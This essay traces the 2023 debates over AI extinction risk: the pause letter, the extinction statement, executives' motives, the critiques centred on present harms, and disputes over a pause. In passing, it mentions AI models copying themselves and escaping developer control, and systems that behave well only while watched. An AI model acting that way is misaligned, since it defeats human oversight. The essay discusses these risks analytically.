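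Musk's part in the letter drew more suspicion. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* first called his foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". Tegmark laughed at the idea that the letter was a plot to slow down a competitor, and told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) notes that news soon emerged of Musk backing his own ChatGPT rival, "TruthGPT".

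Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whose work FLI had cited, complained to Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". (She and other AI ethicists also objected to the letter's priorities, as a later section discusses.) Altman made a similar complaint at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) event in April, saying the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". FLI answered that the computing power used in training is a good proxy for a model's abilities, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. That would have worked reasonably well, but the letter itself gave no threshold.

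Altman told the same audience that he agreed with parts of the letter. Business Insider quotes him as saying that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 before releasing it. He also said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, and in May he told the Senate that it had no plans to start within six months. By his account, then, the company's next big model would have waited about as long as FLI wanted anyway, but he declined to make a public commitment that others could check.

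No leading company paused. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

Some people thought FLI had asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), which TIME published on the day the letter appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that he respected the signatories but had not joined them because they were understating the danger. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He argued that governments should be ready to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce it. His proposal made the letter's six-month pause look moderate, and also gave opponents a vivid example of where the argument might lead.

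### Hinton resigns and Altman testifies

On 1 May, the New York Times published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton, then 75, had done much of the early work on neural networks and shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have". According to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, he added on Twitter that Google had behaved responsibly.

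Hinton mattered because the usual reasons for dismissing the concern did not apply to him. He had not come up through effective altruism or depended on its grants, and he was leaving an AI company rather than promoting one. His reputation does not make the argument correct. His best-known remark in the interview was about "bad actors" using AI, but within weeks he was also speaking publicly about the separate worry of a machine with goals of its own.

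Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists the other witnesses as Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI methods who had signed the pause letter. Government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI, Altman told the senators, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*. He made three proposals:

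- a new agency to license the most capable models, with the power to take a licence away;
- safety standards that a model must meet before release, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control;
- audits by independent experts.

Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, read out a sentence from Altman's blog in 2015 that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry would do the world significant harm, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". This was a milder warning than the one he had written in 2015, and it reached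 a larger audience.

### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its 22-word statement on 30 May. The signatories called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on par with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Within months, the president of the European Commission quoted it.

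Hinton and Bengio headed the list. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig, as well as executives from Microsoft, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. It says that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who did not sign. Musk did not sign either, and nobody has established whether he refused or the organisers never asked him.

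Effective altruists' money mattered much more to this statement than to the pause letter. Open Philanthropy granted the Center for AI Safety about $5.2 million in 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4 million in April 2023, a month before the statement came out. GZERO Media reports that Bankman-Fried gave the centre $6.5 million in 2022, which the managers of bankrupt FTX later considered trying to recover. The total is about $15.7 million, from two funders that belonged to the movement or grew out of it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, has denied being an effective altruist. In July he became safety adviser to Musk's new company, xAI, for a salary of $1 and no equity, according to TIME.

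| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Main known money | Buterin; Musk in the early years | Open Philanthropy; Bankman-Fried |
| Request | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | Make extinction risk a global priority |
| Immediate cost to a leading AI company | Delay to its next model | None |
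| AI company heads who signed | Mostaque, Leahy, Musk | Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei |
| Prominent people who did not | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Yudkowsky | Musk, LeCun |

### Why a sentence succeeded where the letter had not

Hendrycks deliberately kept the text short. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that dilutes the message. A long list also gives anyone who dislikes one item a reason not to sign. Bengio and Russell, who had supported the pause, could sign the same sentence as Altman, who had not.

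The centre's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a further aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Common knowledge means that people believe something, know that others believe it, and know that the others know. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in the industry expressed concern in private but assumed that only "a handful of doomers" agreed. For them, signing was a "coming-out". The organisers first approached a few eminent scientists, including Hinton, and the statement then spread to the laboratories. By then, a cautious executive ran little risk of being the only one to sign.

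Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, noted that Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking nuance and then signed a 22-word statement with hardly any. In Meyer's view, the statement's lack of detail appealed to the chief executives because it made the technology sound powerful without limiting what their companies could do next.

The pause letter would have been awkward for any of the three to sign. A chief executive who signed would have had to either keep training and look hypocritical or stop alone and lose ground to competitors. FLI had also described the companies as being in an "out-of-control race" and argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, so the three would have been endorsing criticism of themselves.

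The terms were hardest on OpenAI, because its competitors could have kept training until they matched GPT-4. If Hassabis and Amodei had considered only their own companies' interests, they might have welcomed that. But they didn't sign either, which suggests that they disliked the precedent or doubted that anyone could enforce the pause. FLI believed that the companies privately wanted to stop and that a joint commitment would relieve the pressure on all of them. That may have been true, but a letter from outside gave no company any assurance that the others would stop.

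### What Musk and Altman had said in 2014 and 2015

Musk had warned about AI years before the 2023 letters, although much of the press treated the executives' warnings as new. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* quotes Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called the statement "without precedent", which was probably true of it as a joint declaration by competitors. In August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a talk at MIT that October, he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat and suggested that national or international regulators should oversee it. Fortune (2020) reports that Bostrom's views influenced him.

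In February 2015, when he was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal later read out. In a second post soon afterwards, he called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. That June he told an audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. He was joking, but the remark describes the next decade of his career fairly well. OpenAI was not founded until December 2015, and it had no product to sell for years.

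### Why warn the world about your own product?

We would expect people who sincerely fear a technology to say so before they have anything to sell, to put money into making it safer, and to accept limits on their own business if competitors will accept them too. Musk and Altman meet the first expectation. So does Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy on AI risk by 2017, years before he had a company of his own. The evidence from 2023 is thinner on money. In July OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superhuman systems, but a promise is weaker evidence than actual spending.

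Litan said the executives kept building AI because of "competitive pressures", and Tegmark said much the same. This is also Hinton's "normal excuse", which is easier to believe when a competitor really is about to release the same thing. An executive who thinks somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, and trusts no one else to do it carefully, can be sincere and still act almost exactly as a cynic would. We can therefore infer little about what these executives believed from their decision to keep building AI.

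The marketing explanation was popular with journalists. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy, because a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says "The paranoia is the marketing", and quotes Altman calling the move to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. If marketing is the main motive, we would expect the warnings to cluster around product launches and to focus on the product's power rather than its faults. We would also expect other companies to copy the warnings if they work, and executives to repeat them to the largest audiences possible.

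The warnings multiplied after chatbots took off, which fits the theory that they were marketing, but the other evidence fits it badly. Meta was also selling itself as an AI company, yet its chief scientist was mocking the idea of extinction. Altman toned down his warning for the Senate. ChatGPT already had users, and warning ordinary customers that the industry may kill them is an odd way to attract them. The theory is most plausible if the warnings were aimed at investors and ambitious engineers, who might respond better.

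The theory also does not easily explain why the professors on the list signed, since they were not selling AI products. An essay in Undark extends the theory to them by arguing that AI scientists gain from believing their work is important enough to end human existence. That may be true of some, but the theory then covers almost anyone who knows enough about AI to have an opinion, and it still does not easily explain Hinton, who gave up a senior post at Google.

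The most serious charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit its leading firms. If the charge is true, executives should welcome regulation in general, ask for rules that newcomers find hard to meet, and resist rules that would hurt their own companies. Altman's proposed licensing agency looks like a good example. IT Brew reports the objection that licences could give a few companies a virtual monopoly, and the Los Angeles Times compares the campaign to Facebook's, in which the company asked for regulation and then had a say when the laws were written.

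In Altman's defence, GeekWire reports that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. That would spare small start-ups but could cover any that tried to compete with those companies.

Altman's conduct in Europe counts against him more. On 24 May, six days before the extinction statement appeared, he warned that OpenAI might have to leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. In June TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied officials in Brussels to weaken parts of the act. The draft dealt mainly with ordinary harms from products, so a person could fear extinction and still dislike it. Even so, OpenAI's behaviour fits the capture theory, which predicts that a company will call for regulation in general but lobby against specific rules.

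In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, said the same month that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change. Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of what LeCun had written. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could talk about the existential threat, which did not fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. This answers Ng's charge only as it applies to Hinton, not to the three executives. The accusers had interests too, since Meta was giving away its Llama models and stood to lose from strict licensing, and Ng ran a fund that invested in AI start-ups.

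Apart from the question of anyone's motives, both men also thought the danger was unreal. Ng compared the alarm to old panics about novels, elevators and cars, though he granted that this one had prominent scientists behind it. LeCun argued that people wouldn't build a system they found to be unsafe. But the signatories of the pause letter were complaining that companies in a race find it hard not to build things. LeCun's argument would be stronger if a leading company had shown in 2023 that it was willing to stop.

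Some critics suspected that AI companies were behind the statement. The Los Angeles Times reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected with executives' calls for regulation. However, Open Philanthropy listed its grants on a public website, and the known money came from philanthropists rather than AI companies. Still, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, whose fortunes provided most of that money, had both invested in Anthropic. They had been concerned about AI before they invested, so their concern more likely led to the investment than the other way round.

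On the evidence of 2023, belief best explains why these executives warned at all, since some of them had been doing so when it brought them little but ridicule. Self-interest better explains the remedies they chose. They supported a global priority that carried no obligations, and Altman supported licences that OpenAI could expect to obtain, but none of the three supported the one proposal that would have delayed their next models. The two motives are compatible, and an executive who believes that the safest company should lead will find them very hard to tell apart. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that American AI must not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation.

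## The charge that extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics of the 2023 letters argued that talk of a speculative extinction diverts attention, money and lawmaking from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and misinformation. This criticism would apply even if every executive who signed were sincere.

This charge combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who hear about extinction come to care less about bias or misinformation. The second is that legislators have little time for AI and waste it on imaginary disasters. The third is that funders pay for work on superintelligence with money that would otherwise have gone to studying the systems people already use. Critics have mostly not shown that present harms got less attention or money than they would have otherwise, which each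 claim requires. Evidence that extinction gets a lot of attention, or more than it deserves, isn't enough.

### The reply to the pause letter

In the pause letter, FLI cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March 2023 the paper's listed authors objected. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, called it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and blamed longtermism for the distraction. They named three present harms that they said the letter ignored: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. (FLI had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, but as questions about what was coming.)

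They called for regulation that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also argued that describing a chatbot as a budding mind shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. If so, the distraction would benefit the company whether or not anyone intended it. Reuters quoted one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don’t have."

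By the summer the editors of *Nature* had taken up the charge. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes their view that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a more personal version, in which members of the elite worry about extinction because any lesser harm from AI would reach other people long before it reached them. That may explain some of the anger in the dispute, but it is a theory about who worries, and it could be true even if extinction warnings drew no attention away from present harms.

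### The TESCREAL critique

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a history of the concern that grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). They argued that all seven grew out of eugenics and share a hope of using technology to remake humanity. The extropians were a 1990s circle that discussed uploading minds to computers, singularitarians want to bring about machines cleverer than humans, and cosmists expect humans to merge with their technology.

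The link to eugenics runs mainly through transhumanism, a term that the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley popularised in 1957 (Religion News Service, *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, makes the link to crowding out. It argues that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups while using talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, also draws out an engineering argument that nobody can make a system safe if its uses are "undefined". That argument is separate from the history, and people who fear extinction could accept most of it.

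Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the account is "highly polemical" and leaves out many strands of AI's history that don't fit it. Hinton, for example, came to the worry through neural networks. Torres, a former transhumanist and self-described "ardent apostate", replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder and that there is good reason to be upset.

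Brennan makes the fullest objection from inside the grouped movements in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it costs lives, but both assume that AI will shape the whole future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections, which a medieval peasant would notice before any of their disagreements. Brennan objects that Torres treats shared premises as shared beliefs, as if anyone who holds one of the seven views must hold the rest. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals don't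 count as TESCREALists, which is fair, but the label still covers both people who want to stop AGI and people who are eager for it.

Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and "The philosophy doesn’t really enter into it." This seems mostly right, because the calculation at the start of this history, in which a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe made AI safety work look cheaper than bednets, counted only people now alive.

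Writers still use the critique. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a November paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, builds on it to argue that the humanity these movements promise to liberate leaves out Black and marginalised people. If so, that would help explain why some people who worry about extinction have said little about facial recognition or biased hiring software. But to learn whether voters or senators who hear about extinction risk then forget about other problems, one has to study them rather than the origins of the idea.

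### What happened when people read about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings distract the public from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, that presented AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

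Participants in the February study then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, while those in the May study rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant they would be if they occurred. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have gone down.

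| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

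The p-value, adjusted here for the number of hypotheses, is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one has a p-value below that threshold. The one decrease, in perceived impact in May, has a p-value just above it. This is the only result that could support the critics, and it didn't reappear three weeks later in a larger sample. In the June study, people also rated present harms above existential ones on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact.

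So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation. But this may not settle even the claim about the public. Someone using a rating scale can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper that runs one story on its front page has to leave out another. The experiment added extinction stories to people's reading, while critics worried partly that such stories would replace stories about present harms. Years of coverage might also affect people in ways that five headlines can't.

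Hoes and Gilardi did not measure legislators' time or research funding, so their experiments cannot show whether extinction warnings divert either. Some readers have missed this limit. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, rejects the general charge that existential risk distracts from immediate harms, saying "the claim simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

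Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the story. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the warnings have probably taken little public attention from present harms, and the donors who funded them have the most reason to complain.

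### Legislators' time and research money

The most detailed case about money and politics comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to the longtermist arithmetic, in which even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm confined to the present. In their view, longtermists can't simply agree to share the agenda, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

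They are right about how the arithmetic ranks harms, and leaving out future generations wouldn't change the ranking much, since eight billion deaths also outweigh most other harms. But funders need not give everything to the top-ranked cause, and Brennan points out that large ones such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that help people later. Money that a longtermist withheld from AI safety also seems unlikely to go to research on algorithmic bias. Given the movement's other interests, it would more likely go to work on pandemics or malaria.

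For evidence on funding, Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for "AI safety research focused on alignment". Their notes trace this figure to a tally posted on LessWrong in 2023. It is very close to the $330 million that Campos and Schiff give for the whole field. If the two totals cover the same grants, a good part of the money went to things other than alignment, including $55 million for the policy centre at Georgetown. In the notes, Loi and colleagues also compare job adverts that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted by 29 August 2025, and find fewer research openings on "Societal Impacts" than on speculative dangers. Two companies' adverts on one day are thin evidence, and they don't show whom the companies would have hired if nobody there feared extinction.

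Their better example is the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropists. A foundation can bring new money into a field, but public research budgets have to cover everything, so a pound spent on aligning future systems could have paid for auditing the software that a welfare office uses today. Loi and colleagues don't show that any such project lost out. Still, if crowding out is happening in research, it would most likely show up in public budgets.

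They suggest why companies might prefer the longer-term worry. Either AI stays under control and profits are safe, or it doesn't and nobody is left to care about profits. A company can therefore fund safety research without threatening its business, whereas a rule on data or working conditions costs it money immediately. This explanation fits safety research and a one-sentence statement well, but it fits a pause badly, because a pause would have cost the leading companies more than most rules about bias, and they declined to support it.

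The main evidence on legislation is that Open Philanthropy's programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This is good evidence of access, but showing crowding out would require an example such as a bill on automated hiring that lost its hearing to a bill on superintelligence, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't name one. The European Union's AI Act is a partial counterexample, since the final law of 2024 put duties on the most capable models while keeping its rules for ordinary products.

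Still, the claim about legislators is the most plausible of the three. Committees have limited time for hearings, and senators could have spent the hours they used asking Altman about his worst fears on surveillance instead. But nobody knows how much of that time would have gone to AI at all without the extinction warnings. When Torres restated the critique to Religion News Service in May 2026, Torres focused on the beliefs behind the AI companies and did not mention bills or budgets.

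### Whether one rule can serve both worries

The usual reply is that societies deal with several risks at once and can do so here. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes it with a rule of thumb that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could end the species. He argues that since leading researchers put the danger from AI far higher, dismissing it as fearmongering is reckless, even for someone who thinks the researchers are probably wrong.

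This is a good answer to *Nature*'s editors, who wanted people to stop talking about the subject, but a weaker one to AlgorithmWatch. Price admits that time and money are finite, and recommends a "joined-up approach" because decisions about today's AI constrain what people can do about tomorrow's. But Loi and colleagues were complaining about something close to a rule that the biggest possible disaster always deserves a hearing. Like Price, they also connect present and future risks. They argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, and that an eroded democracy may be unable to cooperate against an existential threat, so even someone who cared only about extinction would have reason to protect rights. They concede that showing how far longtermists neglect such paths would take empirical research.

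The two sides agree more easily on particular rules than on why they matter. "Stochastic Parrots" proposed watermarks and records of origin in 2021 to help people tell real media from synthetic, and its authors backed the pause letter's call for them. They also agreed with FLI that unelected technology executives should not be making the decisions, but they didn't want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money making them either. FLI asked for a six-month pause, whereas Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

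## Disputes inside the movement over publicity and a pause, 2022 to 2025

Effective altruists who believed that AI might kill everyone disagreed about whether to tell the public and whether to ask anyone to stop building it. Until late 2022, most of those with money or influence were wary of both. Karnofsky's doubts about publicity dated from 2016, and by 2022 people in the movement had several more reasons for caution.

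### The case for keeping quiet

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) set out the reasons she kept hearing from colleagues against trying to slow AI. Many thought a campaign would mostly slow American companies, and mostly the careful ones, so that people who worried less would build the technology first. Others valued their friendships with AI researchers, who might stop listening if the safety community turned on them. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers thinking of safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Many also assumed that the argument for AI risk was too difficult for the public, since even professors of AI rejected it.

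Some also feared that warnings would inspire more companies like OpenAI. This fear and the fear of being laughed at could apply to different listeners. A warning that nobody believes won't start a race, but entrepreneurs could see a business plan in a warning that politicians dismiss as science fiction.

A few people ignored the caution. In a comment on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory says the group has tried to inform the public since 2021 and has published four pieces in TIME and about 35 elsewhere.

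### Grace's reply to the arms race

Grace thought her colleagues were applying a double standard. They had worked for about 15 years in the hope of designing a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic because it would require coordinating many people. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, nuclear power and many medical treatments. By her account, American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades while the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

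Few of those technologies would have given one country power over the rest, however, so the arms race needed a separate answer. Grace gave one with a simple game. Two sides each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If nothing else can go wrong, each side should build whatever the other does. Grace then added a 50 per cent chance that any building at all destroys everything, costing both sides 10. These are your average payoffs:

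| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Now the best choice is to copy the other side. With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and never better if it is above 90 per cent. In between, both sides will hold back if they trust each other and build if they don't.

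Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers, including an important one that treated extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times worse, holding back together becomes stable once the chance of destruction passes about 8 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold doesn't move, because a side facing a determined builder runs the risk of extinction anyway. So for most people who worry about AI, whether to race in this game depends on what each side expects of the other, which is a reason to start talking to China early. Grace noted that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, China could propose that both do so.

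She denied that asking for caution betrayed AI researchers. They had no right to endanger everyone, she argued, and many were worried themselves. The median researcher in one survey gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. If a campaign would damage the safety community's friendships, she added, people outside that community could run it. Her evidence that the public would listen was thin and came mostly from chats with strangers, including a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago.

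Better evidence came within months, when the pause letter and the extinction statement drew far more support than the older caution had led people to expect. MIRI reported that Yudkowsky's essay calling for a worldwide ban was TIME's most-read page for a week. After that, it was hard to argue that nobody would take the subject seriously, though the objections about AI races and lost allies remained.

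### The pause debate of September 2023

That September the EA Forum invited researchers, forecasters and campaigners to debate a pause, and others joined in. Nearly all of them thought AI could be very dangerous, but none of the invited writers defended the six-month pause FLI had requested, partly because most expected the companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big models anyway. David Manheim (2023) opened *What's in a Pause?* by complaining that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy means little when the policy has no details.

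The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* records the main positions below and the points each post had received from readers' votes.

| Writer | Proposal | Main reason | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holly Elmore, campaigner | Indefinite global pause, won through public pressure | Companies should have to prove that their models are safe | 263 |
| Nora Belrose, EleutherAI | No pause | It would hurt safety research and cause a sudden jump later | 141 |
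| Anonymous researcher at a large AI company | Pause when tests show danger | Safety researchers would have better models to study | 100 |
| Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI | No indefinite pause | Enforcing it could require a global police state | 90 |
| Rob Bensinger, MIRI | International halt to large training runs | Companies are close to building something lethal | 74 |
| David Manheim, ALTER | Pause while governments set up a regulator | Treaties and agencies take years to build | 73 |

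Elmore's post scored highest, so the Forum's readers were at least willing to hear the case for going to the public. But they upvote interesting arguments as well as correct ones, and Belrose's post drew the most comments in the debate.

Much of the argument was about what would happen during a pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that safety researchers need to try an idea, see how a model behaves and correct it. During a pause, they could test ideas only on models like GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and, in her view, produced mostly useless theory. MIRI had admitted that its research had largely failed.

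The comparison seems unfair to a pause, since researchers in 2023 would still have had GPT-4, which their predecessors lacked. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) thought people could already learn a huge amount from existing models. Several commenters also doubted that good behaviour in a chatbot shows much, because a system with other goals might behave well while humans have power over it. Belrose's point is stronger for dangers that appear only in more capable models, because nobody can study those during a pause. This was the anonymous researcher's main reason for wanting to pause later.

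Belrose's second argument concerned what people call an overhang. If governments stop large training runs but chips keep improving, the progress builds up, and the first company to resume can jump ahead all at once. She estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which comes to 16 times more after ten years and 256 times more after twenty. Algorithms improve too. Barnett cited an estimate from image recognition that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every nine months. At that rate the gain over ten years would be roughly 10,000-fold, and a ban on better chips would not prevent it. (A pause would presumably slow this progress, since researchers could no longer test ideas on the largest models.)

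But over six months, the same two rates combine to less than a doubling. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long pause that ends abruptly, but a weak objection to a short pause. Elmore accepted that the overhang could in principle make a pause too dangerous, and suggested raising the legal limit on computing power on a schedule. Belrose doubted that governments would manage anything that careful.

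Barnett worried that a pause might never end. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months and later phased it all out. He argued that AI would be harder to ban than nuclear power because it might eventually become cheap to train, and then only intrusive surveillance everywhere could stop people from training it. The anonymous researcher replied that banning further research and better hardware would be much easier than policing every computer, though hardly anyone in the debate thought governments would go that far.

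Manheim concluded that the disagreement was mostly about predictions and very little about values, since people who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause and people who didn't were open to one. Belrose and Bensinger fit that pattern. The anonymous researcher didn't, and wrote that becoming more or less hopeful about alignment would change nothing, because the question is whether a pause improves the odds, whatever they are. That is the right question, and someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can still think a pause would lower it.

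### Company policies or protests

In October 2023, Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately, and might need to keep it mostly paused for decades. He put the chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world at between 10 and 90 per cent if people built advanced AI soon and on the current path. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce only a partial one, such as a ban in a few countries, or a ban on large training runs with no limit on chips. He thought researchers might then move abroad, or progress might rebound faster than before.

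So Karnofsky promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would make it stop until it had adequate protections. People who think the danger is remote can accept such a policy because they don't expect to have to stop. Karnofsky hoped these policies would lead to wide agreement that some conditions justify a pause. He said they were not enough without regulation, and he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei.

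The obvious weakness of these policies is that the company judges whether it has reached its own limit. Karnofsky answered that regulators could start from the policies and make them stricter. This requires political pressure, and he thought at least somebody should try to mobilise the public, though he had not decided whether it was a good use of his own time.

The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* describes Elmore as a Harvard-trained evolutionary biologist who ran the American side of PauseAI. PauseAI began in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, and calls for an indefinite international pause until developers can guarantee safety and there is democratic control. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* records that on 29 September Elmore protested at Meta's building in San Francisco against the company releasing models it could never recall. A second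 protest took place before the British government's AI summit that autumn.

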